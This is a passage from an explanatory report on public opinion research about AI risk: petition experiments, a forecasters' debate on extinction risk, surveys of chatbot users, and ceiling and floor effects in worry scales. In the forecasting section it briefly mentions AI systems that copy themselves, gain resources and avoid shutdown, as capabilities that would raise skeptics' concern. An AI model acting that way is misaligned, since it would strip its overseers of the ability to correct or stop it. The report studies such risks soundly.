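The index is 1 if people split evenly between these two petitions and 0 if nobody chooses one of them. Compared with its value among people who read nothing, the index was 0.037 lower after the optimistic statement, 0.095 lower after the balanced one and 0.013 higher after the pessimistic one. The pessimistic statement, the only pure warning, therefore didn't reduce polarization even by this measure.

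The index can fall without the two sides moving closer together. It would fall to zero, for example, if everyone abandoned the optimistic petition for the pessimistic one. The large fall after the balanced statement came mostly from lower support for the optimistic petition, much of it because optimists chose the balanced petition or declined to sign. Pessimists moved less, so the fall reflects optimists giving up their position more than the two sides converging.

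The fall in willingness to sign anything came from people who had expressed no clear view beforehand. They mainly became less willing to take part, although the awareness view implies that they should be the easiest to persuade. Perhaps the statements made them realize how complicated the subject was.

Only about 320 people went on to sign a petition on Change.org. Of these, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so these figures show which petition the most willing participants preferred, but not which statements persuaded them.

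### Traits that did and didn't matter

Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences in response by political ideology, knowledge of AI or country. The ideology result is consistent with parallel persuasion. The knowledge result is a weak test of the awareness view, because the questions covered industrial robots and how language models work rather than whether people had heard the arguments about jobs. Only 24% picked the correct description of how chatbots work from three options, fewer than the third expected from random guessing.

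The result for countries is doubtful. The pessimistic statement increased mentions of job losses by 7.0 points in Germany, 11.5 in the United States and 17.3 in Italy. A gap as large as the one between Germany and Italy would very rarely occur by chance.

The researchers did find that the statements increased polarization in some groups. The next table shows how the pessimistic statement changed these groups' choice of petition, in percentage points. It also includes two groups from the cultural worldview scales, which participants completed at the start of the survey.

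| Group | Willing to sign any petition | Chooses optimistic petition | Chooses pessimistic petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Over 65 | +6.7 | 0.0 | +7.7 |
| Not in work, education or training | +5.1 | +0.2 | +5.2 |
| In jobs highly exposed to AI | +0.6 | −1.8 | +2.9 |
| Negative feelings about technology | −0.9 | −2.6 | +4.5 |
| Individualists | +3.0 | +0.4 | +1.8 |
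| Egalitarians | +2.7 | +0.3 | +1.9 |

The warning clearly made older people and people outside work and education more willing to sign the pessimistic petition, while their support for the optimistic one stayed the same. These findings overlap because many of the people outside work and education were retired. That group has 3,867 members, but only about 2,000 participants were unemployed, out of the job market or in the "other" category, so many of the rest must have been retirees.

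The results for people in exposed jobs and people with negative feelings about technology are much less certain. Both effects are only about twice their standard errors, and with so many subgroups in the analysis, a few such results would appear by chance. The survey also asked about feelings toward technology only at the end, when the statements could already have changed them.

Worldview made little visible difference. Individualists and egalitarians responded almost identically to the pessimistic statement, but they aren't opposing groups, since the scales are separate and a person can be both. Subtracting the egalitarians from the full sample suggests that support for the pessimistic petition fell by about 0.4 points among hierarchical people and rose by 1.9 among egalitarians. Cultural cognition would predict a difference in that direction, but this one is small enough to be due to chance.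 Battiston and colleagues don't compare hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians, the groups that divide most over climate change, or test whether knowledge widens the gap between them.

### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

People who hold firm views about AI can argue for months without agreeing. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an exchange that the Forecasting Research Institute organized in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, who had strong records of predicting world events but no special expertise in AI. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

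For eight weeks, the participants debated on an online forum and met members of the other group for one-on-one video calls. The skeptics also read material on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Before and after the project, everyone estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

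| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The two groups' median estimates moved slightly closer together, but there is little sign that the arguments caused this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing mistake. Their median rose while their mean fell, so they didn't move in a consistent direction.

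Measuring the changes in percentage points also makes the skeptics look more immovable than they were. Their median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which multiplies the odds by 1.2, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, which divides the odds by 1.33. In terms of odds, the two medians moved by fairly similar amounts. But the concerned group's odds were about 333 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 208 times at the end.

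Misunderstanding doesn't explain why the two groups moved so little. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. Skeptics knew, for example, that concerned participants feared instrumental convergence, and concerned participants knew that skeptics thought killing every human would be extremely difficult. A few people still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

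Familiarity with the arguments is a better explanation. The skeptics came from a 2022 forecasting tournament where participants had spent months debating threats to humanity, and the researchers chose people who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1%. The concerned participants worked on AI risk professionally. If people respond most to arguments they haven't heard, both groups should have been hard to move. Battiston and colleagues' participants, by contrast, were ordinary members of the public, nearly a third of whom had no clear opinion. The projects also measured different things. Agreeing that politicians should do something about AI commits a person to much less than raising their estimate of the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 5%.

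The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Skeptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants gave more weight to theory and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. An argument that starts from one of these assumptions will do little to persuade someone who holds the other. Skeptics said they would become more worried if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Participants in Engagious's focus groups may have had a similar preference for concrete evidence, since they responded better to a real incident than to warnings from executives.

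Much of the disagreement was about timing, which nobody could settle in eight weeks. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave fairly similar probabilities, 30% among skeptics and 40% among the concerned, that AI would cause a severely bad outcome, such as halving the population, within a thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic did not expect this until 2450.

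The participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the longer-term risk. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

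The expected changes are this small partly because of how probability works. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A skeptic at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of finding evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. If they thought such evidence was more likely, they should already be more worried. A surprising event could still change their mind a great deal.

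For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust than conformity, because when people whose judgment you respect change their minds, it suggests they have learned something important. If so, a skeptic might learn more from another skeptic who had become worried than from many hours of debate with people who had always been worried.

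## Whether people who use AI respond differently to warnings

The skeptical forecasters said they would worry more if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities. People who use AI every day see its abilities firsthand, though mostly harmless ones such as drafting emails. Some may discount a warning because hundreds of conversations have gone well, or because they would rather not think badly of a tool that saves them an hour a day. Others may find the warning more credible because they have watched a chatbot do in seconds what used to take them a morning.

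A good record with AI should reassure someone more about some warnings than others. Suppose a woman has had 200 conversations with a chatbot and never received a harmful answer. If chatbots gave harmful answers once in every 100 conversations, she would have had only a 13% chance of such a clean record, compared with 98% if they gave them once in 10,000. Her experience is good evidence against a warning that harmful answers are common. But it is almost no evidence about whether a much more capable future system could escape human control, because today's chats would probably be harmless whether or not it could. If users discount both warnings equally, they are probably relying on a general feeling about AI.

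Non-users are a mixed group too. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that about half never use chatbots. Six in ten of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. Fewer than a third said that not knowing how to use them was a major reason. Non-users who avoid chatbots over privacy already distrust them, but a warning may be news to those who have never taken an interest in AI.

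### Lower worry and weaker responses

Using AI could lower people's worry, change how they respond to a warning, or both. The invented averages below are on a 7-point scale of worry.

| Group | Without warning | With warning | Effect of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 4.5 | 4.9 | +0.4 |
| Users, if use only lowers worry | 4.1 | 4.5 | +0.4 |
| Users, if use only weakens the response | 4.5 | 4.6 | +0.1 |
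| Users, if use lowers worry but makes warnings more credible | 4.1 | 4.8 | +0.7 |

A poll can't show whether using AI only lowers worry or only weakens the response to a warning, particularly if most people have already heard the warning. Users would then score 4.5 in the first case and 4.6 in the second, both below the non-users' 4.9, so they would look calmer either way.

The difference matters more as AI spreads. Warnings will remain effective as more people take up chatbots if using AI only lowers worry, but they will have less effect on new users if it also weakens people's response to them.

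### Worry and use in 2026

Polls conflict on whether people who use AI more are less worried about it. Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears found that heavy users worry less. The Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, compared workers who use AI heavily with those who use it lightly and came to a different conclusion: "Familiarity does not breed comfort but brings the matter home." Both findings could be right, since the Phoenix Center was writing about risks to employment, and a worker could lose a vague fear of AI while taking the threat to their own job more seriously.

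Gottfried and colleagues' tables on AI's expected impact split people by age, income and other traits, but not by chatbot use. They still show that inferring the effect of use from differences between groups can be misleading.

| Group | Uses chatbots | Expects harm to society | Expects harm to self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 29 | 66% | 48% | 37% |
| Ages 30 to 49 | 61% | 39% | 30% |
| Ages 50 to 64 | 42% | 38% | 28% |
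| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 28% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 32% |
| Middle income | 49% | 42% | 32% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 24% |

"Expects harm" here means that people think AI's effect over the next 20 years will be somewhat or very negative. Age groups that use chatbots more are more pessimistic, but the income group that uses them most is the least pessimistic. Adults under 30 and people with upper incomes are equally likely to use chatbots, yet the young are 15 points more likely to expect harm to society. Age and income, or related factors such as job security, evidently matter a good deal apart from chatbot use.

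Changes in concern over time don't closely follow AI use either. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose between 2021 and 2026 by 24 points among adults under 30, 17 among those aged 30 to 49, 6 among those aged 50 to 64, and 16 among those 65 and over. The oldest group uses chatbots least, but its concern rose almost as much as that of people aged 30 to 49.

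For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 how concerned they were about eight possible outcomes of AI, including fake photos and audio clips meant to influence an election, job loss and conscious robots. People who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower on the 7-point concern scale, after adjustment for traits such as gender, income and trust in science. They also scored 0.86 points higher on support for developing AI, so use was more closely related to support than to lower concern.

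Palm and colleagues don't list age among the adjustments in their published results, although it is one of the strongest predictors of who uses chatbots. They also didn't show anyone a warning, so their study didn't test whether users respond differently to one.

### Why randomizing the warning isn't enough

An experimenter could ask people how often they use AI and then show a warning to a random half of them. This would give fair estimates of the warning's effect on users and on non-users. But the difference between those estimates wouldn't show whether using AI changes how people respond to the warning, because people chose whether to use it.

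Optimism is a likely confounder. If optimists respond less to warnings and are more common among AI users, AI use will appear to weaken the response even if it has no effect. Different levels of trust in scientists could create a difference between political parties in the same way.

Adjusting for optimism would help only if researchers had measured it before people started using AI. Using a helpful chatbot can make someone more optimistic, and adjusting for that optimism would hide part of the effect researchers want to measure. Worry can also make people avoid AI, so users may be calmer than non-users even if using AI calms nobody. The three-country experiment on politicians' statements recorded feelings about technology, but these can't substitute for a measure of use because many people use tools they dislike.

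A campaign that only needs to choose its audience can expect less from AI users if they respond less to warnings, whatever the reason. But to predict how today's non-users will respond once they start using AI, researchers have to randomly assign people to use it or not.

### Office tasks with and without ChatGPT

For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia ran an experiment with 1,041 working-age people in Britain in July 2023. Participants improved a badly written email, judged two opposing essays on universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers randomly encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. They expected the ChatGPT group to become more worried about their jobs and more negative about AI. The table shows the share of people who agreed with each statement or thought it likely.

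| Statement | Without ChatGPT | Effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 points |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 points |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 points |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 points |
| Technology will replace my job within five years | 19.1% | −2.7 points |
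| I will lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9.2% | +0.2 points |

The first four effects are statistically significant, and the two on jobs are not. The share who saw a threat to humanity fell by between about 4 and 16 points, allowing for the margin of error. The fall was about 10 points among men and 11 among women. This is direct evidence that using AI can lower worry, but people answered the questions straight after the tasks, so the effect may last only a few minutes.

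Perhaps the tasks made AI seem less powerful. When participants described in their own words how society should deal with AI's effects on work, those who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly more about the technology's limitations. But most of them also rated it as useful, which could have made AI seem friendlier without making it seem less powerful. Neither impression is a good reason for people to revise their view of extinction risk, because using AI to correct an email reveals very little about what future systems will do.

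The participants weren't typical of the public. YouGov asked 34,211 people whether they had used ChatGPT and drew the participants from the 16% who had their own account. Of the participants, 23% said they never used their account and only 30% said they used it at least weekly, but people who had avoided ChatGPT altogether might have reacted differently. The experiment also used tasks that ChatGPT does well. Participants might have left more worried if the chatbot had, for example, invented a legal case.

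Participants who used ChatGPT worried less but supported government-provided training more strongly, by 0.21 points on a 5-point scale. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) attributes this to concern for others who might suffer from a technology the participants themselves expected to benefit from. It cautions that the results come from an early stage of AI and that people may feel more at risk as companies use it more widely.

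Haslberger and colleagues tested whether using AI lowers worry. Nobody in the experiment read a warning, so the results don't show whether using AI weakens the response to one. Participants who used ChatGPT might have dismissed a warning afterwards, or been unusually shaken by it. The researchers suggest combining experience of AI with information about it.

### Working for an algorithm

A field experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had combined the two a few months earlier, in February 2023. The researchers first asked American workers whether they favored using algorithms instead of people to make public decisions, such as where to send police patrols, who gets parole and who receives food stamps. They then offered the workers a choice between rating comments for $3 and cataloging texts for $1. Almost everyone was likely to prefer the $3 job.

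The experiment varied three things at random:

- Either an algorithm or a named member of staff appeared to decide which job the worker got.
- The worker got either the better-paid job or the other one.
- The comments in the job described AI's benefits, AI's harms, or the future of fashion.

Both jobs were actually the same. Workers read eight expert comments and rated each from very negative to very positive. In the AI versions, seven comments leaned one way and one the other. Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer asked the workers again about algorithms in government, and 1,502 answered.

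Having an algorithm as a boss reduced workers' satisfaction with their assignment and the effort they put into it. But it hardly affected their views on public policy, whether the algorithm gave them the good job or the bad one. The largest estimated effect was +0.010 on the researchers' index of support, with a margin of error of about 0.015. Reading the positive comments about AI raised support by 0.043 to 0.045 on the same index.

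Workers who read comments about AI's harms were 8 points less likely than those who read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to increase enforcement against illegal construction. Those who read about its benefits were 12 points more likely to support it. The comments made little difference to views on using AI for parole and restraining orders, where few people wanted it involved to begin with.

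The researchers also split workers at the midpoint of their original views. Reading about the harms made those who had favored algorithms less favorable but had little effect on skeptics. Skeptics became more favorable after reading about the benefits.

The researchers did not report a direct test of whether experience changed the effect of the information, but two of their analyses allow a rough comparison. The main analysis of the comments covered only workers with a human boss, and a second added workers with an algorithmic one. The positive comments had nearly the same effect in both. If working for an algorithm had made people much less responsive, the effect should have been smaller in the second analysis.

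This check is too crude to rule out a real difference. When the effect is compared between two halves of a sample, the margin of error is twice as wide as when it is estimated once in the whole sample. Here it would be roughly 0.035, almost as large as the effect itself. The check also applies to good news about AI, which a worker might accept as usual while discounting a warning.

Being assigned one job by an algorithm is also quite unlike using AI. The workers didn't ask it anything, see how it worked or get any help from it, and only 15% of them were familiar with ChatGPT, which had come out less than three months earlier. They answered questions about government policy rather than danger. The experiment is good evidence that people don't generalize much from a brief encounter with an algorithm and that information can still change their views, but it is weak evidence about how daily chatbot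 users would respond to a warning about human extinction.

### Assigning both the experience and the message

*How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, by Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger, describes the design of a larger experiment, with 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. Each participant watches one video of experts predicting AI's economic consequences and another that simulates working with AI, either as a helpful coworker or as a competitor, a combination that the British study lacked. The researchers randomly assign a positive or negative version of each video.

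This design could show whether a gloomy forecast affects people who have just competed against AI more than people who have just worked with it. As described, though, every participant encounters AI and gets a forecast, so there is no control group for either. The study measures views on social policy, which changed separately from worry in the British experiment.

A fuller test would recruit non-users, ask a random half to use a chatbot for several weeks, and then show a warning to a random half of each group. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the test would need about 3,100 people to detect a fall in the warning's effect from 0.4 to 0.1 points, as in the invented table. That assumes everyone does as the researchers ask, but seven in ten American non-users told Gottfried and colleagues that they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year. If only half of those asked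 to use one did, the measured difference would halve and the test would need four times as many people.

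## Whether the already worried have stopped moving or the scale has run out

People who already agree with a message often shift less than people who disagree with it, as most of Guess and Coppock's results on guns, wages and the death penalty show. A campaigner might conclude that further warnings are wasted on people who already worry about AI. But suppose a woman answers 7 on a 7-point scale of worry, reads a new warning, and answers 7 again. There are three possible reasons:

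- The scale has no higher answer. The warning alarmed her further, but she had no way to report it. This is a ceiling effect.
- She already knew everything in the warning, so it gave her no new reason to worry (pretreatment).
- She rejects the further claim. She worries a great deal about fake videos and lost jobs, but the warning was about human extinction, which she considers a fantasy.

What another message could do for an already worried person depends on whether her views have stopped changing or she has reached the top of the scale. Researchers could tell which by asking a question where her answer isn't already at the maximum.

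| Why she didn't move | Same warning, question with more room | New argument, question with more room |
|---|---|---|
| No higher answer | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Already knew the content | Little effect | Clear effect |
| Rejects the further claim | Little effect | Clear effect only if it answers her objection |

### One shift that looks like three

A ceiling can shrink an effect long before everyone reaches the top answer. Suppose each person has an underlying level of worry, these levels follow a bell curve within each group, and people call themselves "very concerned" if their level is above a fixed cut-off. This is a probit model, in which

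share very concerned = Φ(*m* − *c*)

Here *m* is the group's average worry and *c* is the cut-off for being very concerned, both in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. If 10% of a group are very concerned, the group's average is 1.28 standard deviations below the cut-off. A warning that raises everyone's worry by 0.3 standard deviations narrows that gap to 0.98 and raises the share who are very concerned to 16%.

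The same is true of probabilities. The lower half of the table uses the earlier Bayesian example, in which a warning doubles everyone's odds of an AI disaster.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share very concerned | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
| | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| | 90% | 94% | +4 points |
| Estimated probability | 5% | 9.5% | +4.5 points |
| | 50% | 66.7% | +16.7 points |
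| | 90% | 94.7% | +4.7 points |

Within each half of the table, the warning affects everyone equally, yet a comparison of percentage points would suggest that people in the middle responded two to four times as strongly as the rest. In the probit model, this is because many people in the 50% group are just below the cut-off, whereas most people in the other groups are far from it. The figures also look different if researchers count the people who are *not* very concerned. In the most worried group, that share falls from 10% to 6%, a drop of about two fifths.

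Averages have the same problem. Almost 40% of the people Palm and colleagues surveyed in 2024 were already "extremely concerned" that someone could use fake photos and audio to manipulate an election. Suppose underlying worry follows a bell curve and the scale can't record any worry above its top answer. A warning that raised everyone's worry by 0.3 standard deviations would then raise this group's recorded average by only 0.16. If only 5% had given the top answer, the average would rise by 0.28. In the class that Rafe and colleagues call Extreme Alarm, where 94% gave the top answer about impersonation, it would rise by about 0.01.

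How much further concern can rise on the scale depends on the harm. Fewer than 30% of Palm and colleagues' respondents were very or extremely concerned about robots caring for the elderly, so the effect of a warning on that subject could be easier to detect. The mean across all eight harms was 4.45 out of 7, which also leaves room for an increase. But if a warning about one harm raises concern about it by 0.4 and doesn't change the other seven answers, the mean rises by only 0.05.

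### Differences that a change of scale can remove

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the general problem with a 100-kilometer drive. The same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes for a driver going 40 km/h but only about 14 minutes for one going 60 km/h.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out which conclusions still hold after such a change of measure. In the memory experiments he discussed, researchers count correct answers but want to know how much information people have stored. They usually assume only that more information produces more correct answers, not that the two rise in proportion. Loftus took one invented set of results, in which people seemed to forget faster in one condition than in another, and applied four possible curves linking information to correct answers. Two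 of the curves preserved the difference, one removed it and one reversed it.

Worry about AI has the same problem, because nobody knows whether the step from 2 to 3 on a worry scale is as large as the step from 6 to 7. An order-preserving rescaling changes the size of the steps but not the order of the answers. The next table shows which differences between groups such a rescaling can remove, assuming for simplicity that everyone in a group gives the same answer.

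| Pattern | Low group | High group | Can rescaling make the changes equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low group rises more | 2.5 to 3.1 | 6.0 to 6.1 | Yes |
| High group rises more | 2.5 to 2.6 | 6.0 to 6.5 | Yes |
| Low group falls, high group rises | 2.5 to 2.3 | 6.0 to 6.4 | No |
| Low group overtakes high group | 4.0 to 5.0 | 4.5 to 4.7 | No |

In the first two rows, the groups occupy separate parts of the scale, so stretching one part and shrinking the other can make unequal changes equal, and vice versa. When the groups start far apart, rescaling can therefore turn parallel persuasion, convergence and polarization without backfire into one another.

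However, if a warning backfires, lowering one group's answers while raising the other's, no order-preserving rescaling can turn the fall into a rise. If the group that starts lower overtakes the other, its change remains the larger one after rescaling, because it passes through every point the other group does and more. Loftus calls both patterns crossover interactions.

Groups that start with similar estimates and end with different ones are a borderline case. At the Harvard event, this happened with newcomers' and better-informed attendees' estimates of AI risk. If both groups started with the same estimates, no rescaling could make their changes equal. But a small starting difference could have gone undetected, and Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that this is especially likely near the ceiling or floor of a scale.

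Researchers often overlook the problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions in a journal's 2008 volume and classified only four as able to survive every order-preserving rescaling. When they gave 100 students and academics a graph of an interaction that rescaling could remove, only four recognized that it could be removed.

None of this matters much when only the answer counts, as in a vote. In the probit example, an organization that needs a majority to vote for a law gains 12 points from the middle group and 4 from the most worried group, so it should probably advertise to the middle. But the smaller gain doesn't show that the most worried group has become indifferent to warnings.

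### Why averages need more care

If a warning would leave every dismissive person less worried than they would be without it, the group's average worry falls on any scale that preserves the order of responses, so the reversal doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Real groups usually include some people who become more worried and some who become less, and then the average can rise on one scale and fall on another.

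Suppose ten dismissive people read nothing and all rate their worry at 3. Ten similar people read a warning, after which four answer 1 and six answer 4. Their average is 2.8, which looks like a small backfire. But if the difference in worry between a 1 and a 3 is the same as between a 3 and a 4, each 1 should count as a 2. The average is then 3.2, and the warning has raised average worry.

To rule this out, researchers can compare the share of each group that scores above each cut-off on the scale. If that share is never higher among people who read the warning, and is lower for at least one cut-off, then their average is lower whatever spacing one assumes between the answers. The example fails this check because fewer readers answer 3 or more (six out of ten, compared with all ten of the others), but more of them answer 4.

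Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that even this check isn't enough, because each answer covers a range of feelings. In one of their invented examples, 28% of group B and 20% of group A are "very happy", while 19% of B and 20% of A are "not too happy". Group B has the higher average however the answers are numbered, as long as happier answers get higher numbers. But if happiness follows a bell curve in both groups, it is more spread out in B, and the unhappiest 13% of B are unhappier than the unhappiest 13% of A. A scale that gave enough weight to extreme misery would put A ahead. Bond and Lang conclude that researchers can almost never rank two groups' average happiness without further assumptions, and their argument applies equally to worry about AI.

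That describes what is possible, but in practice people may use scales fairly evenly. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* and found only mild departures from equal steps. They also replicated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers. The assumption of equal steps seldom affected whether an effect was positive or negative, or whether it was significant, but it often affected the relative sizes of effects. The assumption is therefore less of a problem for tests of backfire, which are about direction, than for claims that one group moved twice as far as another.

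### The priority question at Harvard

Kestin and Soares asked attendees at their event whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. Attendees answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The results for the 89 people who answered both before and after look very different depending on the summary.

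| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Share who agreed at all | 93% | 96% |
| Share who strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The audience's median answer did not change. The number of people who agreed at all was already near its maximum and rose by about two. The number who strongly agreed rose by about 11, so nearly half of the 24 people who had not strongly agreed beforehand moved to the top answer. The other 65 had already chosen that answer, so the scale could not register any increase in their agreement.

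The same shift in support could produce both the 3-point gain in overall agreement and the 12-point gain in strong agreement. In the probit model, if everyone's support rose by 0.35 standard deviations, overall agreement would go from 93% to about 97% and strong agreement from 73% to about 83%. Both figures are within two people of the actual results. Whatever caused the rise, a ceiling can appear or disappear depending on whether the cut-off is any agreement or strong agreement.

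The same audience had more room to move up on the probability question, where the average estimate beforehand was 50.5%. People can evidently think a risk deserves the highest priority without being sure that it will happen. However, the seven answer ranges were unequal steps in terms of odds. Judged by the midpoints, moving from the 40–60% range to the next one up multiplies the odds by 2.3 and counts as a rise of 20 points. Moving from 80–95% to the top range multiplies them by 5.6 but counts as only 10 points. Very worried attendees therefore needed a larger change in odds to register any movement, and that movement counted for fewer points.

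### Floors among the dismissive

Floor effects can make a warning look useless among people who dismiss AI risk. Suppose half of them are at least slightly concerned and 1% are very concerned. If their concern rises by 0.3 standard deviations, the share who are at least slightly concerned goes from 50% to 62%, but the share who are very concerned goes only from 1% to 2%. A study that reported only the share who were very concerned would make the dismissive seem impossible to persuade, even though their concern had risen as much as other groups'.

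The scale can also hide backfire among people who start at its lowest point, because their scores can rise if a warning persuades them but can't fall if it makes them even less worried. People who start at the highest point can report less worry but not more.

The limits at the top and bottom of a scale can make two groups appear to converge when they haven't. Suppose 100 people answer 1 on a 7-point scale and another 100 answer 7. A warning pushes half of each group up by one point and half down by one point, so the average underlying change is zero. The scale can't record moves below 1 or above 7, so the recorded averages become 1.5 and 6.5, and the gap between the groups appears to shrink from 6 points to 5.

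### Questions with more room

The simplest remedy for a scale that has run out is to add more answers, but this doesn't always help. In an experiment with 4,800 Americans in June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi measured how capable people thought AI was of causing existential harm, using both a 5-point and a 10-point scale. Headlines about existential risk raised the answers by 0.25 points on the 5-point scale (about 6% of its range) and 0.31 points on the 10-point scale (about 3%). Only the effect on the 5-point scale remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Participants rated existential harms well below immediate ones, so a ceiling was probably not the main problem.

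A longer scale mostly adds answers in the middle. If the top is still labeled "extremely concerned", people who would have chosen 5 out of 5 may choose 10 out of 10. Adding a stronger answer above that one, such as "more concerned than about any other issue", would help more because fewer people would choose it before reading a warning.

Ashkinaze and colleagues switched to sliders from 0 to 100 for their satellite experiment, partly to reduce ceiling effects, after answers to two questions about science funding had barely changed. Policy views changed much more the second time, but the subject was also different, so we can't attribute all of the difference to the sliders. In both experiments, the personal stories mostly raised the lower end of the distribution of answers about how close the risk felt. Either people who felt the risk was remote responded most, or those who already felt close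 to it had less room to move up the scale.

Letting people give a probability in their own words or numbers allows the most and least worried to answer much more finely. Researchers can then compare changes in odds, as with the forecasters' estimates. But answers of 0% and 100% have no usable odds, so researchers have to replace them. If a person moves from 0% to 1%, their odds appear to roughly double if the zero is replaced with 0.5%, and to rise roughly a hundredfold if it is replaced with 0.01%. A few such people could decide whether the dismissive group appears to have moved most, so researchers should choose the replacement value in advance and also report the results with several others.

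Researchers can use trade-off questions to find out what people would give up for safety. A man who answers 7 on the worry scale with or without a warning might accept a two-year delay in AI-designed medicines if he hasn't seen the warning and a five-year delay if he has. But his answer also depends on how much he values the medicines and whether he thinks a delay would make AI safer. Some opinion surveys already mention a policy's drawbacks. A University of Maryland survey presented arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including the argument that enemies could gain an advantage. Afterwards 74% favored the treaty, down from 81% in 2024. To measure how worried the supporters were, researchers would also have to vary the size of the drawback.

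Signing a petition or donating money can show whether people who say they are extremely concerned will act on their concern, but acting isn't simply a higher level of concern. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two studies in which people talked to AI models about causes such as nuclear disarmament. In the first, the conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in that study and the eight persuasion strategies in the second, those that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. How much people learned was strongly associated with changes in attitude but not with signing. Treating signatures as an extension of the worry scale would therefore mix up two effects. Signing is also a yes-or-no outcome, so the probit arithmetic applies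 and a group in which almost nobody or almost everybody signs will show only a small change.

### Statistical corrections

Researchers can also keep the original question and model the underlying worry. An ordered probit model extends the earlier calculation to several cut-offs, one between each pair of neighboring answers, and estimates

underlying worry = α + β₁ × warned + β₂ × group + β₃ × warned × group + random variation

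"Warned" is 1 for people who read the warning and 0 for the rest, and "group" is 1 for people who were already worried. β₃ is the difference between the two groups' responses to the warning. In the example where shares of 10%, 50% and 90% rose by different amounts, the model would correctly estimate a shift of 0.3 for every group. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, recommend such models because researchers who treat the answers as ordinary numbers have no sure way to detect the resulting distortions.

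The correction's accuracy depends on its assumptions. The standard version assumes that underlying worry follows a bell curve, that the spread is the same in every group, and that everyone uses the same cut-offs. A warning can violate the last assumption by changing what the answers mean to people. After reading about human extinction, a woman might reserve "extremely concerned" for extinction and lower her answer about job losses to "very concerned". The model would count this as a fall in worry, although she worries about jobs as much as before.

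Unequal spread is a problem when a warning divides a group. Allowing each group its own spread can help, but it can also fail, as an extreme example from Bond and Lang shows. In one group, 55% are "not too happy", 45% are "very happy" and nobody gives the middle answer. A bell curve can leave the middle category empty only if it is infinitely wide, and since more than half of the curve lies below the lowest cut-off, the model's estimate of the group's average happiness is minus infinity. A warning that alarmed some readers and amused others could produce a milder version of the same error.

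Censored models, also called tobit models, suit sliders and other fine scales. They assume that answers match people's worry up to the top of the scale, and that anyone more worried than that gives the top answer. In the example with 40% at the top, such a model could recover the true rise of 0.3 from the recorded rise of 0.16, provided the people at the top form the tail of the same bell curve as everyone else. Researchers can't check this from the data, because everyone at the top gives the same answer. With 94% at the top, the estimate for the whole group would depend on the 6% who still had room to move.

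## How far estimates for subgroups can be trusted

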